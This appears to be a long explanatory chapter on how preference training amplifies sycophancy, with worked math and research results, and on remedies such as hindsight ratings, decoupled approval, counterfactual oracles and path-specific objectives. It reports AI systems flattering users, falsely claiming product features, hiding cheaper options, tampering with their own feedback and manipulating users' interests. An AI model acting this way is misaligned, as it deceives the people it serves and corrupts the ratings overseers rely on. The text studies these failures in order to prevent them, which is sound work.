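Suppose the founder writes that her plan is ready, and the starting model agrees with her in 20% of its replies and points out the missing cost in the other 80%. When raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reward depends only on whether a reply agrees with her or corrects her.

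Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by $e^{0.405\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$, which is about 7.6 at β = 5. The odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 1.90, so the trained model agrees with the founder about 65% of the time. This happens without any increase in the raters' bias, because training applies the same mild preference five times over.

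| Optimization pressure β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% | 37% |

A weaker preference still has a large effect. If raters chose the agreeing reply only 56% of the time, about the largest advantage any one feature had in the 2023 analysis, the model would go from agreeing 20% of the time to about 45% at β = 5. These values of β are illustrations. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so β = 5 may have a quite different effect in one company's training than in another's.

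### When a behavior grows

Real replies don't come in two groups with fixed rewards, so Shapira and colleagues derived a result for the general case. Let $g(x,y)$ record any feature of a reply, such as whether it endorses the user's false belief or cites a source that doesn't exist. In the trained model, the average of *g* is a weighted average over the starting model's replies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\, e^{\beta r}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

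Subtracting the starting average gives the change that training causes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when *g* and the weight tend to be high together. Since *Z* is always positive, a behavior grows exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive among the replies the starting model already writes.

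For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the change takes a form that is easier to read. Let *p* be the share of starting replies that have the feature, $m_1$ the average weight of those replies, and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Only differences between rewards matter, so in the founder's example we can set the reward to 0 for correcting replies and 0.405 for agreeing ones. At β = 5, $m_1$ is then 7.59, $m_0$ is 1 and *Z* is 2.32. The share of agreeing replies rises by 0.16 × 6.59 / 2.32, or about 0.45, from 20% to 65%.

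Under weak pressure the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the result becomes simpler still:

$$\text{change} \approx \beta\, p(1-p) \times \big(\text{mean reward of agreeing replies} - \text{mean reward of correcting replies}\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the reward gap. If it is positive, a little training makes the model agree more. At β = 1 this approximation predicts a rise of 6.5 points, close to the true 7.3. At β = 5 it predicts a rise of 32 points, but the true rise is 45 because exponential weights compound.

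The formulas use only each reply's score, regardless of how the reply got it, so the same rule determines how much more common replies become whether they exploit a rater's existing bias or change the rater's judgment.

### Picking the best of several replies

Developers can also apply a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to make models more persuasive.

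Here N plays the part of β. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than *y*. Shapira and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

With N = 8, a reply that outscores 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as common, and a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes one-sixteenth as common. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing replies are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. This result is exact for the replies that users see, whereas reinforcement learning in practice only approximates the exponential formula.

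Best-of-N uses the order of the rewards, not their size. In the founder's example, where every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one, it picks an agreeing reply whenever the candidates include one. Four candidates raise agreement from 20% to 59%, and sixteen raise it to 97%. A reward gap of 0.001 would give the same figures as a gap of 0.405. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect, but a tiny difference in reward can still matter a lot if it is consistent.

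### How comparisons create the gap

Training amplifies a reward gap between agreement and correction that comes from the raters' comparisons. The reward model learns this gap from mixed pairs, which contain one flattering reply and one correction. Comparing two flattering replies, or two corrections, shows only which one raters like better.

To summarize those pairs, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair statistic. For the Bradley-Terry model it is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply $y_1$ to the correcting reply $y_0$:

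$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the developer has unlimited data, *B* equals the reward gap. In the founder's example every mixed pair has a 60% win rate, so *B* is 0.405.

Raters reward accuracy as well as agreement, and *B* measures the net effect of the two preferences. It is positive only on prompts where raters' preference for agreement, whether from kindness or a shared misconception, outweighs their preference for accuracy. *B* depends on the prompt and not on the topic. Raters could favor agreement both with a founder who is sure her plan is ready and with one who is sure hers is hopeless, so a dataset with equal numbers of each would still teach the model to agree.

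Human choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the paper gives a bound for that case. Suppose the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the average error is two percentage points and probabilities are between 10% and 90%, a *B* of 0.405 means the fitted reward gap must be at least 0.18. With larger errors, *B* and the gap can have opposite signs. In one constructed case, no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates of four replies, and *B* is 0.316 while the fitted reward gap is −0.066.

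### When the prediction changes

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so optimization barely changes it. In the last column of the table, a model that starts out agreeing with a mistake 1% of the time still does so only 7% of the time at β = 5.

That protection is temporary, because training multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a much larger reward gap. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the reweighted model exactly. The starting model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. They then applied the reward from a judge, another copy of the model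 instructed to favor agreement with the user. At β = 4 the error rate rose to 37.7%. Because the researchers built the bias into the judge, this result shows how much reweighting can increase a rare error, but not how much it would do so with real raters.

A rare fault is also hard to find before training. The researchers tried to correct the judge by replacing its scores with the true ones on a sample of the starting model's answers. About 97% of those answers were right, so the sample rarely included the wrong answers that the judge overrated. Even with 256 answers in the sample, the error after reweighting stayed above 33%. The same thing happened in a second experiment with a concealed fault. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge gave credit for documented vital signs, whether or not anyone had measured them. At the start, 1.6% of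 the notes contained three or more invented readings. After the researchers revised the judge using eight labeled notes from the starting model and trained the model against it, the share rose to 19.8%.

A second exception arises when raters strongly dislike some agreeing replies. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth gushes so much that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies still win 54% of the comparisons. But a 1% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, which pulls the average over all the mixed pairs down to −0.09. The reward gap is therefore negative, so weak training makes the model agree less, even though raters chose agreement more often. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible at any average win rate below 100%.

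But the sign of the average reward determines the outcome only under weak optimization pressure. In this example, the reversal disappears once β passes about 0.1, because training soon removes the gushing replies and leaves the agreeing replies that raters like. At β = 5, the model agrees with the founder 63% of the time, almost as often as it would have without any gushing replies.

Strong optimization pressure can also make agreement rarer even when agreement has the higher average score. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in twenty, which explains the problem so well that it scores 3. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 26% of replies. At β = 2 it falls to 8%, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the replies. The same arithmetic works against the user if the rare high-scoring reply is a persuasive defense of her mistake.

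### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To test whether agreement scores higher than correction in practice, Shapira and colleagues reused two of the 2023 sycophancy tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure.

For each prompt, the researchers used opposite hidden instructions to have a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user's mistake. They scored the replies with three public reward models, of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, that other developers had trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user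 only suggested an answer.

The reward models therefore favored the correction on most prompts. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each gap, and some prompts are poor tests of false agreement. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had, and applied best-of-N to a different model, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user's mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second. This result was likely in advance, since the same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the replies, but it does show that a tilt measured on replies one model wrote on instruction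 also appears in another model's ordinary replies. A version of the Llama model that had also gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts, though this compares only one pair of models.

### Limits of the analysis

The main weakness of the measurement is that the replies were written to order. The instruction to support the user may have made the replies more encouraging or confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Since raters tend to mark down hedged answers, part of the measured gap may be due to tone. A balanced set of 64 replies of each kind also gives little information about how often a real chatbot would write each kind, which is the *p* in the formula.

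The theory also assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and training that reaches the exact exponential solution, while real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and real training stops early. It does not easily explain a 2023 result in which best-of-N selection made models repeat users' mistakes less often while reinforcement learning made them do so more often. The two methods weight replies differently, so the formulas allow them to have opposite effects, but nobody has shown that this explains the result. Shapira and colleagues also did not train a chatbot to test the amplification from start to finish or to try the agreement penalty they propose as a remedy.

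They also treat the reward as fixed, while many developers refit the reward model on the trained chatbot's own replies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that refitting can reinforce the errors the chatbot is exploiting, most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value. Their one test on a language model was small, used simulated preferences and did not measure sycophancy.

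### How much preference training adds

Amplification explains a rise in agreement during preference training, but in some open models that rise is small. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning generally added the most. In a test of whether models give up correct answers under pressure, preference training lowered the sycophancy score for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 points for OLMo 3.

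On a test of how much models agree with users' opinions, preference training did not change SmolLM3's score and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 points. It raised OLMo 3's score by 2.2 points, compared with 8.0 from supervised fine-tuning and 11.7 from a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards come mainly from automatic checks of the answer.

These results are compatible with the formula, which takes the starting model's rate as given and allows preference training to raise or lower it. They are evidence against the idea that raters' taste for agreement is the main source of sycophancy in every model. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, though "alignment tuning" can include supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

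Preference training may also increase sycophancy even when raters don't reward it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the stage in which OLMo 3 learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on the preferred replies alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as the original training did, while each of six methods that contrast the two replies in a pair raised it at least as much. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. The paper's explanation is that a teacher model can pass sycophancy to a model trained on its replies, even when the examples themselves are neutral. If that is right, a chatbot could become more sycophantic even after its developer removed every comparison in which raters rewarded agreement.

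## Taking the rating from someone the reply has not swayed

The founder gives reply B a 9 partly because B has convinced her that her plan is ready. If the rating came from someone B hadn't convinced, B would lose that part of its advantage, and training would have less to amplify. Researchers have proposed four ways of getting such a rating. A developer can show the rater how things turned out, ask her about a reply other than the one she received, score an answer only when nobody has read it, or estimate how she would have rated the reply if it hadn't changed her.

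### Rating in hindsight

A founder who rates reply B right after reading it has to guess what will happen if she follows it, and B influences her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that she rate the reply after seeing what it led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some would hurt people, so they use a language model to simulate the consequences.

In the founder's case, the chatbot sends its reply and a simulated founder decides what to do next. A second model, the world model, simulates the consequences. After reply B, she sends the plan out, an investor asks what it costs to find a customer, and she has no answer. After reply A, she fixes the forecast first. The rater sees each reply together with its outcome before choosing between them.

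The formal version separates two things that an immediate rating mixes together. Let *z* be the founder's state of mind after the reply, *s* the true state of the world (such as what investors look for), and $U(s, z)$ the value of what happens when a person in state *z* acts in world *s*. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

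In the first formula, *s* comes from her own belief *b*, which depends on *z*, so a reply that makes her optimistic raises the value directly. In the second, *s* comes from the world model's belief $P_W$, so her state of mind still affects what she does, but not how well it turns out. This works only if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included B's assurances, the world model might simulate investors who agreed with them.

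Liang and colleagues tested the method in a virtual shop with three products, much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. True utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the needed feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest product that meets the need, divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 for one when another costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

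Llama 3.1 70B served as both the rater and the world model. The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons per task. The rater made these comparisons either immediately or after learning whether the chosen product had the feature. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
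| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. The researchers found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice. A small world model did nearly as well as a large one, which suggests that the simulation needn't be very accurate, at least when the only outcome is whether a product has a feature.

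Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots, both versions of Llama 3 8B. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everybody rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
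| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was. This is direct evidence from real people that the moment after reading is a bad time to ask for a rating. The evidence is narrow, because participants were given a requirement, read replies the researchers had generated beforehand, and spent about five minutes on a purchase that cost them nothing.

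A separate check compared the simulated rater with people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shop chatbots, and the majority agreed with the simulated rater every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it would match people on harder questions.

Training in the shop also had small effects on other tests. On a measure of how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, Llama 3 8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight. Training on hindsight reduced false claims about products much more than it reduced agreement with users.

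### What a simulated outcome leaves out

The rater in these experiments usually had only partial hindsight, meaning she learned about the product the shopper bought but not the others. Liang and colleagues report a failure that resulted from this. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two models had the racks, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The shopper bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain.

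The founder could lose out in the same way. Suppose the chatbot tells her to halve her funding target, and simulated investors then agree to the smaller sum. She'd be pleased with the advice, because she couldn't tell from the outcome that they would have paid the full amount once she had fixed the forecast. Showing her every alternative would solve this, and the researchers tried that in the shop, calling it oracle hindsight. But that is harder to do for a founder, who might have done any number of things, than for a shop with three products.

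How far ahead the simulation should run is partly a mathematical question. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference between two ways of replying is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount and the *r* terms are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps can leave an error of 3.1 points, while fifty steps leave less than 0.05. The bound covers only the error from stopping early, and doesn't cover errors in what the world model simulates.

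The researchers correctly argue that the chatbot can't gain by distorting the world model, because the model's errors don't depend on the reply. But the chatbot can still exploit a constant error. If the simulated investors are too generous, "send it now" will earn good hindsight ratings whatever the plan looks like, and training will make that advice more common. This is again the difference between exploiting a bias and shifting the rater, except that the bias is now in the simulation.

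Simulated people are another source of error. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack information needed to reproduce the user's behavior. It corrects the description by comparing a simulated conversation with the real one. A developer could do this with founders whose conversations are on record, but a future meeting with investors has no record to compare against.

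### Does hindsight bring back delayed influence?

Hindsight gives a reply credit for later events, and the case for myopia was that a system should get no such credit. By contrast, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate preferences favors instant gratification, and that developers should count long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, adds that companies rarely measure such effects and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. Simulation is one way to supply those signals.

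Both sides have a point. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can reveal the later harms of influence, as with clickbait, but can also make influence worthwhile despite lower ratings at first. They prove a general version of the second effect for a person who can switch, once and permanently, from one set of views to another. If the person would give higher average ratings after the switch than they ever could without it, influence is the best policy for maximizing total ratings over a long enough horizon. Reply C is an example, because it makes the founder easier to please later.

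Whether C can again earn a high rating under hindsight simulation depends on what it changes in the founder. If C changes only her beliefs about investors, the world model's investors still ask about the missing cost, she is embarrassed, and she gives C a low rating. But if C changes what she wants, for instance by persuading her that raising money is for people without vision, she might watch the simulated rejection happily and rate C highly.

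The formal argument assumes that a reply can't change the rater's preferences. The experiments also kept preferences fixed, by giving every shopper a requirement that the chatbot couldn't talk them out of. The results therefore show that hindsight exposes false beliefs, but not what happens when a reply can change the standard the rater uses to judge the outcome.

A developer could close this gap by scoring the simulated outcome against goals that the founder wrote down before the conversation. Carroll and colleagues call the drawback reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a patient's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorses at first, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The drawback seems small for the founder, whose goal of raising money is fairly stable over a few weeks. It would be larger for someone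 asking whether to leave a marriage.

### Asking about a different action

When the founder rates in hindsight, she is still rating the reply that influenced her. Decoupled approval asks her about something else. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed the method at DeepMind and described it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

They were concerned with tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever delivers its feedback. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. As in MONA, training can then be myopic because the supervisor has already considered those consequences. But a myopic agent still gains from an action that immediately corrupts its own feedback. To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and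 asks the supervisor about the second, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the founder's agent can edit the spreadsheet where she records her ratings. Fixing the forecast deserves a rating of 6. Editing the spreadsheet deserves a 2, but it adds 5 points to the next rating she enters.

| The founder rates | If the agent fixed the forecast | If the agent edited the spreadsheet | Average, if each is equally likely |
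|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the forecast | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Editing the spreadsheet | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training rates the action just taken, so it records 6 for fixing the forecast and 7 for editing the spreadsheet, and the agent learns to edit. Decoupled training uses every cell, so the extra 5 points go equally often to both rows and the averages still differ by the true gap of 4 points.

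The proof uses the same idea. Write *k* for the action the supervisor judges, δ(*k*) for her true approval and *c* for the corruption. The average adjustment to the model is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

$\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the direction that makes *k* more likely. These directions average to zero over the model's own choices of *k*, because the probabilities always add up to one. The last term is therefore zero, and the corruption drops out. The split on the right is possible only because *c* depends on the action taken and not on *k*. Uesato et al. call this condition query-independent corruption.

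They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw these blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic, with approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Myopic, with approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
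| Long-horizon, with feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopia accounted for most of the reduction in tampering here. The myopic agents didn't go looking for the blocks, but they did grab one when it was on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, bringing it down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. In a second set of agents, trained by Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Uesato and his co-authors caution that myopia will help less in tasks where the best route to the goal runs past many chances to tamper.

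The supervisor in these tests was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiments didn't test human judgment. Decoupling also makes a person's job harder, as the paper acknowledges, because she has to imagine the results of an action that nobody took.

### When the thing to be judged is a text

Decoupling protects the founder's ratings from some effects of what she reads. If a warm reply puts her in a good mood that adds two points to every rating she gives that afternoon, all the replies she might be judging get the same two points, so the effect cancels out. For the same reason, a cheerful progress note would no longer give an agent an advantage in her ratings.

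A persuasive reply, however, mainly raises its own rating and the ratings of replies that agree with it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and say they break the assumption behind the proof, though they suspect the method would still work if these actions were rare enough.

Suppose reply B deserves a rating of 4 and reply A deserves 6, and receiving B makes the founder rate it three points higher without affecting her rating of A. Under ordinary training, B gets 7 and beats A. Under decoupled training, she has received B only some of the time when she rates it. If the chatbot sends B with probability *p*, B's average rating is 4 + 3*p*, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above two-thirds. A chatbot that flatters less than two-thirds of the time would therefore learn to flatter less, and one that flatters more often than that would learn to flatter more.

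Even this is too hopeful, because it assumes that the founder can judge B without being swayed by it. A supervisor can judge the proposal "throw the block" without anyone throwing a block, but the founder has to read B to rate it. B's assurances then sway her as they would in an ordinary conversation, and she rates it higher. Drawing the two replies independently doesn't prevent this, because the corruption now comes from the question she is asked, which contains B.

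A developer could show her a description of B instead, such as "a reply that praises the plan and doesn't mention what customers cost". She would probably rate the description lower than B itself. But whoever writes the description must already have noticed what B leaves out.

### Answers that nobody reads

A developer could keep an answer from swaying its own rating by scoring only answers that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such a scheme for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. The scheme was meant for a very capable oracle that might persuade its keepers to release it, but it would also remove any reward for flattery.

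People usually read a counterfactual oracle's answer, and the oracle then gets no reward for it. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs, and nobody sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until the true answer is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Suppose the founder asks what it will cost to win one customer through a small test campaign. In one case out of a hundred, she gets no answer. She runs the campaign anyway, and the system compares the stored answer with the actual cost.

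The reward for an answer *o* about a quantity *F* is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that the oracle maximizes by giving its honest average expectation. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. If the oracle thinks that the cost is equally likely to be $30 or $90, its best answer is $60.

The oracle's reward never depends on the founder having read its answer, so it gains nothing by making her feel good about $40, wording the answer confidently or inventing an industry survey. It can't predict which answers will be erased, so it has to prepare each one as if nobody will read it. The scheme assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer.

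This method works only for some questions. The developer must specify the quantity completely and name a source from which the system can read the result, and the result must still occur when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The system's answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment when nobody has seen the answer.

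| The founder's question | Can the system score a hidden answer? |
|---|---|
| What will one customer cost in next month's test campaign? | Yes, if she runs the campaign without seeing the answer |
| How much money will investors commit by the end of June? | Yes, from signed agreements |
| Would the product sell better at a lower price? | Only if she tries the lower price |
| Is my plan ready? | Not until somebody defines "ready" as something measurable |
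| What is wrong with my forecast, and how do I fix it? | No, because the value lies in what she does after reading the answer |

People most often bring chatbots the kind of question in the last row, and flattery does its harm on these questions. A developer can break some advice into forecasts, and Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several numerical questions in one erasure event and add the scores together. But an explanation has no later value to check it against.

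The oracle's forecast also differs from what happens, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read it, and the founder has read it. The researchers illustrated this with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network that predicted their profits. When nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its natural profit. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a natural profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but stayed well above zero on public ones.

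For warnings, the gap is desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants a prediction that helps prevent what it predicts. If the oracle tells the founder that investors will commit nothing, and she then fixes the forecast and raises $200,000, the oracle's prediction was wrong but useful. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with, so nobody has to go without an answer, though the result can be only as good as that model.

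The oracle is trained only on questions whose answers are erased before anyone reads them, so with one erasure in a hundred, 100,000 questions yield 1,000 training examples. Each example is available only once the outcome is known, which could take months in the case of the founder's investors. When an answer is erased, the founder also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict an outcome influenced by the second's answer.

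Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer but requires the oracle to choose it from a short list of harmless answers. Its reward must cover only the present question. The short list rules out the kind of long argument that changed opinions in the persuasion experiments. It does much less to prevent praise, because even when the only choices are "ready" and "not ready", the founder still prefers one of them.

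### Leaving out the effects that run through the person

The last of these designs keeps the rater but changes the calculation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) observe that some parts of the world are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They call these parts, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate state. Because nobody wants to specify which beliefs a system should promote, they look for an objective that gives it no incentive to promote any.

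In the causal diagrams described earlier, an action can raise the reward along several paths, and a path-specific objective counts only those that avoid the delicate state. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that results from action *a*, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the state that would have resulted from some default action. Ordinary training maximizes the first quantity below, and path-specific training the second:

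$$U(a,\; Z_a) \qquad\qquad U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})$$

The action still has its direct effects, but the developer calculates the reward using $Z_{\bar a}$, the beliefs the person would have had under the default. The system cannot alter $Z_{\bar a}$, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the person's beliefs.

Suppose the delicate state is the founder's opinion of her plan, and the default is a bland acknowledgment that leaves that opinion alone. Reply B then loses the 2 of its 9 points that came from convincing her, and scores 7. Reply A, which earned 6 partly by teaching her that a cost was missing, scores at most 6, so B still wins. The method removes the reward for changing her opinion but still rewards exploiting her bias. It also removes some of A's credit for informing her, because good information affects her rating through her beliefs, just as flattery does.

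The result depends heavily on the default. If the default were reply A, the founder would already know about the missing cost when judging B, and might rate it 3. Farquhar and his co-authors recommend taking the default from a policy that the developer trusts. But a developer with a policy that reliably pointed out missing costs would have little need to train on the founder's ratings.

Estimating $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$ is also difficult. For effects that unfold over several steps, the researchers explain that experiments alone can't identify it, so they calculate it in simulation. The problem remains for a single reply, because the founder can't take in the content of B without reading B. A developer would need to model how she would rate B if reading it hadn't changed her opinion. One option, which the researchers treat as a special case, is to learn her preferences beforehand and score replies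 against a frozen copy of them.

The framework also covers decoupled approval, which amounts to using the agent's own current policy as the default. The rotation of learners that Krueger and his co-authors tried is a rougher version. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the rotation did badly over many steps because the copies of the environment drift apart, so none of them shows what would have happened in the others.

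### Stability, and a recommender that still changes its users

A system with no incentive to change someone can still do so by accident, so the researchers say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being dropped or used as a mallet.

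They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people keep theirs even though others push them in many directions. They also say that stability seems hard to prove, because one harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, while showing that it's stable takes evidence about everything a system might ordinarily do.

Their own experiment provides a harmful example. It uses the simulated news recommender from Krueger and his co-authors, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earns a point when a user clicks. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training selects among copies of the system, which rewards copies that have made their users predictable.

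The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as acceptable to influence, reasoning that a good service may try to win loyalty. They then changed how selection scored the copies. One version scored each copy as if users still had their original interests. Another used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user would come to like their favorite topic slightly more.

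All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests, but did not eliminate it, without a meaningful loss of accuracy or a change in how loyalty developed. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because users come to like whatever they are shown. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people what they already like. Recommending accurately therefore changed users' interests even though the system gained nothing from the change.

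In the same way, a chatbot with a path-specific objective could still convince the founder that a flawed plan is ready, as a side effect of praise she enjoys. In the paper's more serious example, the content that most interests a user, given their existing beliefs, would also happen to radicalize them.

A smaller test shows how such a system behaves after the harm has happened. An agent must reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the short path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, even because the agent stumbled into them, the agent takes the short path. The researchers consider this reasonable,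 since the agent should respond to the actual state of the world. This means that if a founder already believes her plan is ready, the chatbot will respond to her as someone who holds that belief, however she came to hold it.

Carroll and colleagues object that this family of objectives, which scores a system by how a person would have developed without it, doesn't reward helping the person develop any better. A tutor or therapist is useful mainly because they change the person. Farquhar and his co-authors leave the choice of what to protect to the developer and call it a complicated ethical decision. If the developer treats the founder's opinion of her plan as delicate, reply A earns nothing for correcting it, but otherwise reply B can earn points for inflating it.

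## Correcting the ratings and the reward

Hindsight and hidden answers work for only some of the questions people ask a chatbot. For the rest, a developer can keep the founder's rating, or use an AI judge's instead, and correct the signal before using it in training.

### A penalty for agreement

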